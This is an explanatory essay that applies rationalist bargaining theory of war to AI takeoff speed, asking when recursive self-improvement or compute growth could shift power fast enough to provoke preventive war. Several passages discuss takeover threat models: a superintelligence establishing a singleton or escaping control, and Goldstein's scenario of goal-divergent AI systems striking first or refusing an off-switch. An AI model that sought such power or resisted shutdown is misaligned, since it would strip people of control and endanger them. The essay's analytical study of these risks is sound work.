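# AI Takeoff Speed, Recursive Self-Improvement and the Risk of Preventive Conflict

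## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

A preventive war is one that a side starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In recent years, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied this idea to a country whose AI pulls far ahead of everyone else's. That country might soon be able to dictate terms to its rivals, and they might prefer to act before it can. Preventive action is a wider term that covers open attack, sabotage and other hostile measures meant to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Whether fast AI progress would give states a strong reason to take such action depends on a general argument about war that political scientists developed without AI in mind.

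War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides value. However a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two parties have $100 to divide. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both. The $40 they save in total by not fighting is the bargaining surplus.

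This is still true when one side is stronger. A side with a 90% chance of winning will ask for more, and the other side has reason to concede more, but the cost of war still leaves a range of splits that both prefer to fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs A c_A and B c_B, both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

An expected change in strength does not explain war by itself either, and on this point Fearon disagreed with most earlier writing on preventive war. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer its rival concessions, now and later, that make an attack unattractive. For war to occur, something must prevent this bargain.

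One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own forces and resolve, and gains by exaggerating or hiding them. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to make this kind of misjudgement more common. AI capability cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and the tests for it are imprecise.

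The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides agree on who would win. Fearon allowed for a third obstacle, a prize that the parties cannot divide, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this is also a commitment problem. If two states would fight over an indivisible territory with odds of 60 to 40, they would both do better to draw lots for it at the same odds, because a lottery would avoid the damage of war. They cannot rely on the lottery because the loser may refuse to hand the territory over.

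### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Courts and police make many such deals possible within a country, but there is no comparable authority between countries, so a state will keep a promise only if doing so is still in its interest when the time comes.

Suppose both states foresee a power shift, meaning a change in how well each would do if they fought. To keep the peace, the rising state must offer the declining state at least as much as that state could win by fighting today. The rising state can hand over some of that at once, but it has to promise the rest for later years, when it will be strong enough to take the concessions back. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee against later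 exploitation to a war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

In Fearon's account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, rather than an attack. He offers the Gulf War of 1991 as an illustration. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have held great leverage over a country that relied on oil. On Fearon's reading, the war aimed to prevent that. The argument holds even if the rival is neither malicious nor secretive. Both states understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid the losses of war, but they may still fight because of what the rising state will be able to get later, whatever its leaders intend now.

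The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would never weaken and it would have no need to fight today. But both sides know that once its opponent is stronger, it will prefer accepting worse terms to going to war.

Germany in 1914 is the usual historical case. German leaders feared that Russian military power was rising steeply, and that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, where its gains threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". The preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it produced the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.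 It is difficult to establish how often the motive has mattered in other wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test needs a measure of what leaders expected, which the record of actual military power does not supply.

Better information does not remove a commitment problem. In Powell's example, Britain made repeated concessions to Hitler up to 1939 because it was uncertain about his aims, then went to war as it became more certain that he was an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Similarly, inspections and shared test results for AI would help with misjudgement, but they could leave the commitment problem unchanged or make it clearer.

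In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how a United States that expects to acquire very powerful AI could make its promises of restraint believable to adversaries. A government can give itself a reason to keep a promise, for instance by making it publicly, so that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. This reassures adversaries only if the damage would outweigh what even an aggressive government could gain by breaking the promise, and those gains might be enormous. A financial penalty that looks heavy today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. And an adversary may believe the current leaders but doubt their successors. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult where the adversary is certain that the shift in power is coming, and more feasible where the adversary doubts that the advantage is possible,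 that it would last, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival.

Fearon mentions another remedy, which is to reduce the shift in power itself. If states can transfer the sources of power to each other, the rising state may benefit from giving some away to avoid being attacked. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century diplomats did something similar, which they called compensation: a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. This remedy can fail when the two sides are bargaining over the sources of power themselves. In 1939 the Finns refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the result was a war that neither side seems to have wanted.

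Powell shows that the same mechanism lies behind pre-emptive war, which people often confuse with preventive war. A state pre-empts to gain the advantage of striking first. If attacking gives it much better odds than defending, holding back works like a sudden loss of power, because its opponent may strike first. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns of "pre-emptive war" in the lead-up to one state developing superintelligence, and gives commitment problems as the main reason. In the terms used here, most of that danger is preventive, since it comes from what the rival will be able to do later.

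The cost of deterrence can also lead to war, even without a shift in power. A state must pay to deter a rival every year, indefinitely, and may come to prefer a single attempt to remove the threat. Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". An expensive AI race could create a similar temptation, but this argument has little to do with takeoff speed.

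### Where AI enters the argument

Most past power shifts came from economic growth, industrialisation or rearmament, and took years or decades. AI might produce a quicker one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, to superintelligence, which is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he kept "slow" for decades or centuries and called a transition of months or years "moderate".

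The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI helps to write better algorithms, design better chips and produce those chips in quantity, with each gain speeding the next. Progress that accelerates because AI is doing AI research is called an intelligence explosion. A shift could also come from growth in computing power alone. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are measured regularities that link a model's performance to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it. Researchers often track effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms.

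The most extreme shift in power would give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, because its holder would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to a level it could bear. They add that a government could still act out of fear that a rival will gain one.

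Advances in AI capability matter to the bargaining argument only if they change what would happen in a war. A laboratory can double its models' scores on every test without shifting the military balance, but a modest technical lead could shift it greatly if it gave access to an adversary's command networks. The actor gaining power need not be a state. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to conflict between humanity and AI systems, and expects both information failures and commitment problems to be especially likely in such a conflict.

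### How large and how fast is too much

The theory gives a definite answer to the question of when a shift becomes dangerous. Let everything that the two sides have to divide, from today onward, be worth 1. Write pₜ for the declining state's chance of winning a war today and pₜ₊ₖ for its chance in a war k years from now. The winner takes everything, and war costs each side a share d of the total. The discount factor δ measures patience: a benefit one year away counts for δ times as much as the same benefit today. No peaceful bargain exists if, for some number of years k,

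δᵏ(1 − pₜ₊ₖ − d) > 1 − pₜ + d.

The left-hand side is what the rising state can secure by waiting k years and then fighting, even if it receives nothing in the meantime. Its chance of winning will then be 1 − pₜ₊ₖ, fighting will reduce its payoff by d, and the result is multiplied by δᵏ because it is k years away. No agreement can hold the rising state to less than this amount, since it would do better to break the agreement and fight. The most it can credibly give up is therefore 1 minus the left-hand side. The declining state can fight today and expect pₜ − d. If that is more than the rising state can credibly give up, no promise will keep the peace. Rearranging this comparison gives the inequality above.

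With k set to 1, this is the condition that Powell derives for the shift from one round of bargaining to the next. As he writes it, bargaining must fail when the growth in what the rising state can secure is larger than the bargaining surplus. For very patient states, this means there is no settlement if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than 2d, the combined cost of the war.

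Suppose a declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.1 over nine years, with d = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. War today is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. To prevent war, the rising state could concede everything during those nine years, but that is only 37% of the value of the whole future. After that, the rising state will concede at most a fifth of what remains, because it could get the other four fifths by fighting. Together, these concessions are worth just under 0.496 to the declining state, slightly less than it expects from war. A settlement becomes possible if the fall takes a little more than nine years. At ten years, the best credible offer is worth about 0.52.

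If the decline is spread evenly over fifteen years, the obstacle to peace disappears, because the rising state's best plan for waiting and fighting is worth about 0.38, well below the 0.5 at which peace would become impossible.

Greater damage from war does more to make peace possible than a slower shift does. If d is 0.3 and the whole fall from 0.6 to 0.1 happens overnight, war today is worth only 0.3 to the declining state, and war tomorrow is worth only 0.6 to the rising one. A permanent split that gives the declining state 0.35 and the rising state 0.65 is then better for both than fighting, before and after the shift. With d at 0.1, no fixed split can satisfy both states, because the declining state wants at least 0.5 today and the rising state will leave it at most 0.2 tomorrow.

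The same calculation gives a deadline for other costs and degrees of patience. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 finishes within the number of years shown, no peaceful bargain exists.

| Cost of war to each side (d) | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 31.5 |
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 23.3 |
| 0.15 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 or more | never | never | never |

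These figures depend on modelling choices. In Powell's version, fighting destroys part of the prize, so each side's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by what is left. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the same overall loss as in the example with d = 0.1, the deadline is about six years instead of nine. The two sides can still reach a settlement in the example where power shifts overnight and war is very destructive.

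Who makes the demands matters more. The inequality includes only what the rising state could win by fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes every demand, and once it is strong it takes everything that the other side would rather surrender than fight for. The bargaining surplus then goes to the rising state, and the declining state knows this in advance. Applied year by year to the example with d = 0.1, Fearon's rule leads to war even when the decline is spread evenly over fifteen years. Peace becomes possible only when the decline takes about nineteen years. The 35–65 split also fails, because the stronger state would go on to demand the 35. In Powell's game, the declining state makes the offers, so this problem does not arise. The inequality therefore marks the point past which no bargaining arrangement can prevent war. Short of that point, a settlement exists, but the two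 sides may need some way to stop the stronger state from demanding more afterwards.

### Size, speed and the cost of war

A small enough shift in power never rules out a bargain, however abrupt it is. With d = 0.1, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 leaves room for a bargain even if it happens overnight. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 rules one out only if it finishes within about three and a half years.

A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, and it changes the cost of war as well as the odds of winning. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to zero and the rising state could then win at no cost to itself, the nine-year deadline becomes thirteen and a half years. Even if war today costs each side 0.3, which was enough to make the overnight shift harmless, the deadline is now about seven years. A high cost of war prevents war only if fighting would still be costly after the shift. Nuclear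 weapons are the most obvious reason to expect a very high cost, so the risk of preventive war depends heavily on whether AI could weaken them.

A shift in power can be dangerous even when it is slow, although discussions of AI tend to stress speed. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is spread evenly over nine years, the declining state loses less than six percentage points a year. Comparing its expected payoff from war in each year with that in the next reveals no problem. The problem appears only when one compares today with the end of the process. Krainin (2015) extends the theory from a single jump to shifts over many rounds, and shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war.

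Krainin also finds that such a war may come only after a delay. In the example, if both sides know that the whole fall will arrive at once, fifteen years from now, the condition does not hold today and neither side has to fight. Six years later, when the fall is nine years away, the condition does hold. A long warning can therefore delay war for years without removing the reason for it. If the decline is spread evenly over the same fifteen years, the condition never holds.

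Patience makes war harder to avoid, because a declining state that cares more about the future finds concessions today a poor substitute for what it stands to lose later. This is perhaps the least intuitive result, since in many kinds of bargaining patience makes cooperation easier. At δ = 0.90 the rising state can prevent an attack by making concessions if the shift in power takes five years, but at δ = 0.98 the shift has to take about twenty-four. A government that thinks only as far as the next election has less to fear from a distant loss of power, and so less reason to attack, than one that plans for later generations.

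This argument takes the shift in power as given and foreseen, and it assumes that a war would settle the matter for good. Models in which the weaker side chooses whether to build up, or in which progress is uncertain, can give different answers. A strike that only set a rival's AI programme back by two or three years would also be worth much less than the victory in the example. But a takeoff could be fast enough to lead to war even without the most dramatic form of recursive self-improvement. A nine-year takeoff would count as slow by the usual standards of the AI debate. Yet if it cut a state's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.1, and each side's losses from war equalled a tenth of what was at stake, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 would still not accept the shift peacefully.

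## The case that self-improving AI would shift power suddenly

A shift in power that takes nine years can already be too quick for a peaceful settlement, and many writers on AI expect a much quicker one. They expect AI systems to take over AI research and accelerate it, because developers can run these systems in large numbers and at high speed. A programme that reached this point a few months before its rivals would then pull far ahead of them, and its country would turn the technical lead into military and economic dominance. Rivals who saw this coming would know that no promise could bind a state that dominant, so they would be tempted to attack or sabotage its AI programme while they still could.

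Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, illustrate the acceleration in *Superintelligence Strategy* with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace. A developer that ran 10,000 copies of it would have the working time of a million researchers. The argument also works with a much smaller speedup, and they point out that even a tenfold one would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Whether research would speed up that much is an empirical question, but many researchers take a figure of this size seriously. In a 2023 survey reported by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technology in general would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

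### How a short lead becomes a large gap

Suppose that two programmes are six months apart, and that progress becomes ten times faster for any programme that reaches a certain capability. In the six months between the leader reaching that point and the follower reaching it, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The follower is then five years behind by that measure, although it has not slowed down or made any mistake.

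The table shows the gap, in years of progress at the old pace, between the leader and the follower when the follower reaches the capability at which progress speeds up. This gap equals the lead multiplied by the speedup.

| Lead | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
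| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 years | 6 | 20 | 60 | 200 |

Once the follower speeds up too, the gap stops growing. The follower is still behind by five years of progress at the old pace, but in six months it will be able to do whatever the leader can do today. The gap widens further only if progress keeps accelerating as AI improves, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Once both programmes are moving a hundred times faster than before, a six-month lag equals fifty years of progress at the old pace.

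A lead of this kind lasts only if the leader uses it. If progress levels off, the follower catches up six months later, so the leader has that long to gain something permanent or to keep the follower behind. This also gives the leader a preventive motive of its own. A leader that expects the gap to close expects to become a declining power, and may prefer to act while its advantage is greatest.

Even a gradual speedup can open a large gap. If progress accelerates steadily over five years, from the old pace to ten times the old pace, a follower that stays six months behind will end up five years of old-pace progress behind. The gap takes five and a half years to reach that size, instead of the six months it would take after an abrupt speedup. A more gradual takeoff gives rivals more warning, but it makes the final gap smaller only if they use the extra time to shorten the six-month lead.

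Rivals might catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work. If AI advances at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. Theft that cut the lead to one month would reduce that to ten months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), makes one of the strongest cases for a decisive American lead, but he also thought China could easily infiltrate American laboratories. He expected China to steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities unless the laboratories improved their security. He thought China might even steal a finished automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and overtake the United States by being less cautious.

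AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports a broader objection that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. On this view, AI will develop more like the Industrial Revolution, growing steadily in many places as trade and theft spread the results, and coalitions will form against whoever is in front. The multiplication above partly answers this, because the leader needs only a small lead when its own AI takes over the research and does not have to out-innovate everyone before then. But if the leader still depends on ideas, chips and equipment from elsewhere after that, its progress will not speed up by the full amount.

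### From a technical gap to military dominance

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) discussed whether regulation could slow the development of human-level software or whether competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and how useful a guide the history of nuclear weapons was. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why the pace of research might matter more than any particular weapon. They did not expect drones and other automated weapons to upset the balance between the leading militaries, because a state that was slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But after an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind might be many generations behind in technology. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than any single new generation of technology to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power.

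They also asked whether a government was likely to gain a lead of months or years. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so long delays have occurred even with a weapon that governments badly wanted. If progress were ten times faster, even the shortest of those intervals, three years, would bring thirty years of progress at the old pace. But a monopoly need not lead to domination. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use force to stop the Soviet programme. Shulman and Armstrong answer that an AI leader could preserve its monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths. If so, the leader would become more powerful and also lose less by using its power, and a bargain is hardest to reach when both happen together.

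Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the possible result a "decisive strategic advantage". According to a 2020 summary of the book, a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have time to deal with its potential competitors and establish a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the top of the world order.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted part of this in the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change was slower. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget, the case under discussion, would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity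 rose a thousandfold. He also thought that others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs. The exception would be a sudden change in what was valuable, since a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research capacity abruptly became worth more than almost everything else.

Those figures are less reassuring when the leader is a superpower, because it starts with a large share of the world's wealth and an army to protect it. Grace made a similar point about the Manhattan Project, arguing that the United States might plausibly have used the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but that a small group within it would have found that hard.

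Aschenbrenner's case is about states, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a few months might be enough.

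A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup. At that pace, a lead of two or three years gives a gap of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War, but a one-year lead gives only ten. For a six-month lead to give a gap of 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than before, covering a century in about two years. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of months could suffice because the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new generation of weapons. That argument depends on the systems' hacking ability rather than on the general pace of progress. He argues that better sensors, tiny drones and missile defences would let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces as well, but the Gulf War is no evidence for that because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

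The economic shift in his argument is slower. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would dwarf the followers'. If one economy grows by 30% a year and another of the same size by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade. But if the second economy makes the same jump in growth six months later, the first will never be more than about 12% larger. A short lead produces economic dominance only if growth is far faster than this, or if something keeps the follower from growing at the same rate, such as a shortage of chips or interference by the leader.

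Hendrycks and colleagues describe two possible military results. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most confrontations, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would survive. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome nuclear deterrence too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Participants in the discussion of Grace's guide had already argued over that comparison. Some pointed out that disease had weakened the American empires and that many local people had joined the Spanish side. Another replied that an AI could find human allies too.

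In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves its holder almost no chance of failing, from an overwhelming one, which lets its holder succeed while losing almost nothing. A United States with only a decisive advantage might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from very rapid growth at home, or because a few surviving Chinese warheads could reach American cities. This distinction matters for bargaining because the more the dominant state would still lose in a war, the more it would be willing to concede to avoid one.

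### Why rivals might act first

In his earlier essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies the commitment problem to superintelligence. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break an agreement without fearing punishment by other countries. Its rivals might therefore attack, even though they would much prefer a guaranteed share of its new wealth to risking a nuclear war. Delaney later adds that China would have reason for concern even if it completely trusted American intentions, because if the United States lost control of its superintelligence, the system might disempower China as well.

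Worries of this kind do not depend on today's AI. An essay in the archives of the Foresight Institute, best known for its work on nanotechnology, warned that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Each would feel pressure to begin a full-scale build-up first, and once both were heavily armed, whichever struck first would have an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These precedents show that such an attack is thinkable, but in both cases the United States, which was losing its advantage, held back and chose to live with a new nuclear rival.

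*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. The case for racing assumes that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia have strong reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival. They would fear nuclear retaliation if they attacked it, but they might judge that they could avoid escalation by using only cyber operations or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. They might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

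Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of great-power war, and they reject each of them:

- Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence would mean. In that case they would not be racing for it themselves, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- It might keep its progress secret. But a project of this size would use so much energy, equipment and skilled labour that China would probably notice.
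- Its rivals might think that they could win the race, and so have no need to attack. That requires a very close contest, without the comfortable lead that supporters of racing hope to spend on safety.

Espionage gives the United States a related dilemma. If rivals can steal its research, they can keep up and the United States gains little by racing, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman say that they assume superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and don't argue for it. Someone who doubts that assumption can reject their warning about war, but must also reject the case for racing that depends on it.

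Katzke and Futerman favor an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable around the time of an intelligence explosion, because a state could break out of it so easily and gain so much. Which view is right depends on what a state would expect from building superintelligence first. If it thinks superintelligence would probably escape its control or destroy its political system, as Katzke and Futerman fear, it has little reason to cheat, even if its rival keeps its word. If it is confident of controlling superintelligence, it will be tempted to cheat, and the agreement will face the same commitment problem it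 was meant to prevent.

Rendall and colleagues take the danger of preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers without concrete evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that governments might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Governments may therefore hold back now because they doubt the threat is real, but stop doubting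 it when they have most to fear. An AI race could also make war more likely indirectly, by raising the stakes in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Delaney's rough judgement is that there is about a 70% chance China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives about a 60% chance that it would take hostile action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance of both. The hostile action he has in mind starts with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which he considers much more likely than missile strikes, so the 42% is not an estimate of the chance of war.

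In Goldstein's version of the argument, the rising power is AI itself. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's, so every gain in their capability shifts the balance against humanity. Such gains could come from more data and computing power, from abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, or from self-improvement. Sudden jumps worry him most, because Fearon later argued that rational parties may be able to bargain through continuous shifts. Krainin's results on slow, persistent shifts make that less reassuring. Compromise would be especially difficult because the two sides would be bargaining over power itself. Giving AI systems a limited right to improve themselves would still shift some power to them, and accepting an off-switch would make them weaker. Humanity might attack before the shift, or AI systems might expect this and attack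 first. Goldstein proposes capping gains in AI capability. His argument requires AI systems that pursue their own goals and can act together, which a conflict between two governments does not. It also stops applying once AI is vastly stronger than people, because AI would then lose almost nothing by fighting them.

### Which steps need evidence

Whatever AI turns out to be like, a speedup multiplies any lead the front-runner keeps, and a large and rapid enough loss of power creates a commitment problem. Neither point shows that progress will become ten times faster, that the follower will stay six months behind, or that five years of AI progress would change who wins a war. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* raises a similar objection to the case for racing, which looks straightforward but rests on several separate premises, beginning with the claim that AI could give a superpower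 a decisive advantage.

Turning AI progress into military power is the least certain of these steps, because a programme could be five years ahead in algorithms while its country's factories, shipyards and missile ranges worked at their usual pace. Delaney thinks that a country which developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had studied the same question replied that the chance was below 10%. That reader did not dispute the speed of AI research, but doubted that even superintelligence could reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and expected countries to find defences against drone swarms.

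The chain also requires a takeoff that is fast, but not too fast. Katzke and Futerman argue that only an extremely rapid leap is likely to produce a decisive advantage, because with gradual progress the technology would spread and rivals would have time to interfere. But if the leap is too rapid, it might be over before rivals could notice it and take preventive action. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably be slow enough for China to notice and respond, but still fast enough for the United States to gain a decisive advantage.

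This range may be wider than it looks, because a government that believed a forecast of an intelligence explosion could act on it years in advance. A very fast takeoff would then be dangerous mainly before it began, when the evidence for it was still weak and an attack would be hardest to justify.

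## The case that growth in computing power is enough

Some writers expect a large power shift even if recursive self-improvement is slow or never happens, because one country could own far more computing power than its rivals and keep adding to it. Since 2019, the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputers has doubled about every nine months, as developers bought more chips and chipmakers made better ones. Five years at that pace would multiply performance by about 100, even if no AI system designed its successor.

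### What computing power buys

A developer with more computing power can train a stronger model, but the returns diminish. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction errors by roughly the same fraction, so each further step takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

The developer also needs chips to run the model. If two countries have equally good models but one has six times as many chips, the one with more chips can run six times as many copies to write software, look for flaws in an enemy's networks or design weapons. It can also run six times as many experiments to find out which new methods work. A lead in chips can therefore matter even when the two countries' best models score the same on tests.

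Better methods get more out of the same chips, so researchers track effective compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the idea to investors in a November 2026 video transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). If a model takes 100 units of computing power to train and researchers make training four times as efficient, the company can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would otherwise have needed 400. Anthropic calls such a gain a compute multiplier. Multipliers compound, so a second fourfold gain would let 100 units do the work of 1,600.

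Anthropic expects Claude to discover multipliers by itself eventually, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement, but a multiplier increases effective compute by the same factor when people discover it. Anthropic also tells investors that rivals will find this advantage hard to replicate, a claim it has a financial interest in making. Chips are harder to replicate than methods. A country with 14 times its rival's chips and a method that makes them four times as effective has 56 times as much effective compute. If the rival learns the method, the gap immediately falls to 14 times, but the rival needs more chips or better methods of its own to close the rest.

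### Keeping a lead through a slow takeoff

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a takeoff that lasted years. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restated the argument and withdrew a central part of it. He imagined a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has probably been enough to dominate everyone else. At 10 to 100 times the pace, the equivalent lead would be four months to three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so the front-runner would only have to keep one for a few years.

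Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from discoveries anyone can use, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks a lot.

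This also weakens the case for a sudden shift. A six-month lead grows to five years of progress at the old pace only if the leader speeds up tenfold before the follower does. If shared discoveries speed both up tenfold at the same time, the leader is still ahead by six months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in 18 days.

Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. A reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as the technology, which would help the leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure that this would be enough. Paul Christiano doubted that a single firm could dominate, but he accepted that a major power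 might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. A major power can also accumulate chips, which a rival cannot copy from a published paper.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Dominance could also come through economic growth. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND wrote that an advantage in computing power "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, *More than Meets the AI*, 2025). Tom Davidson works out how large that economic advantage could become in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative.

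If two economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative size never changes. Davidson expects AGI and robots to break this pattern, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. He describes it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

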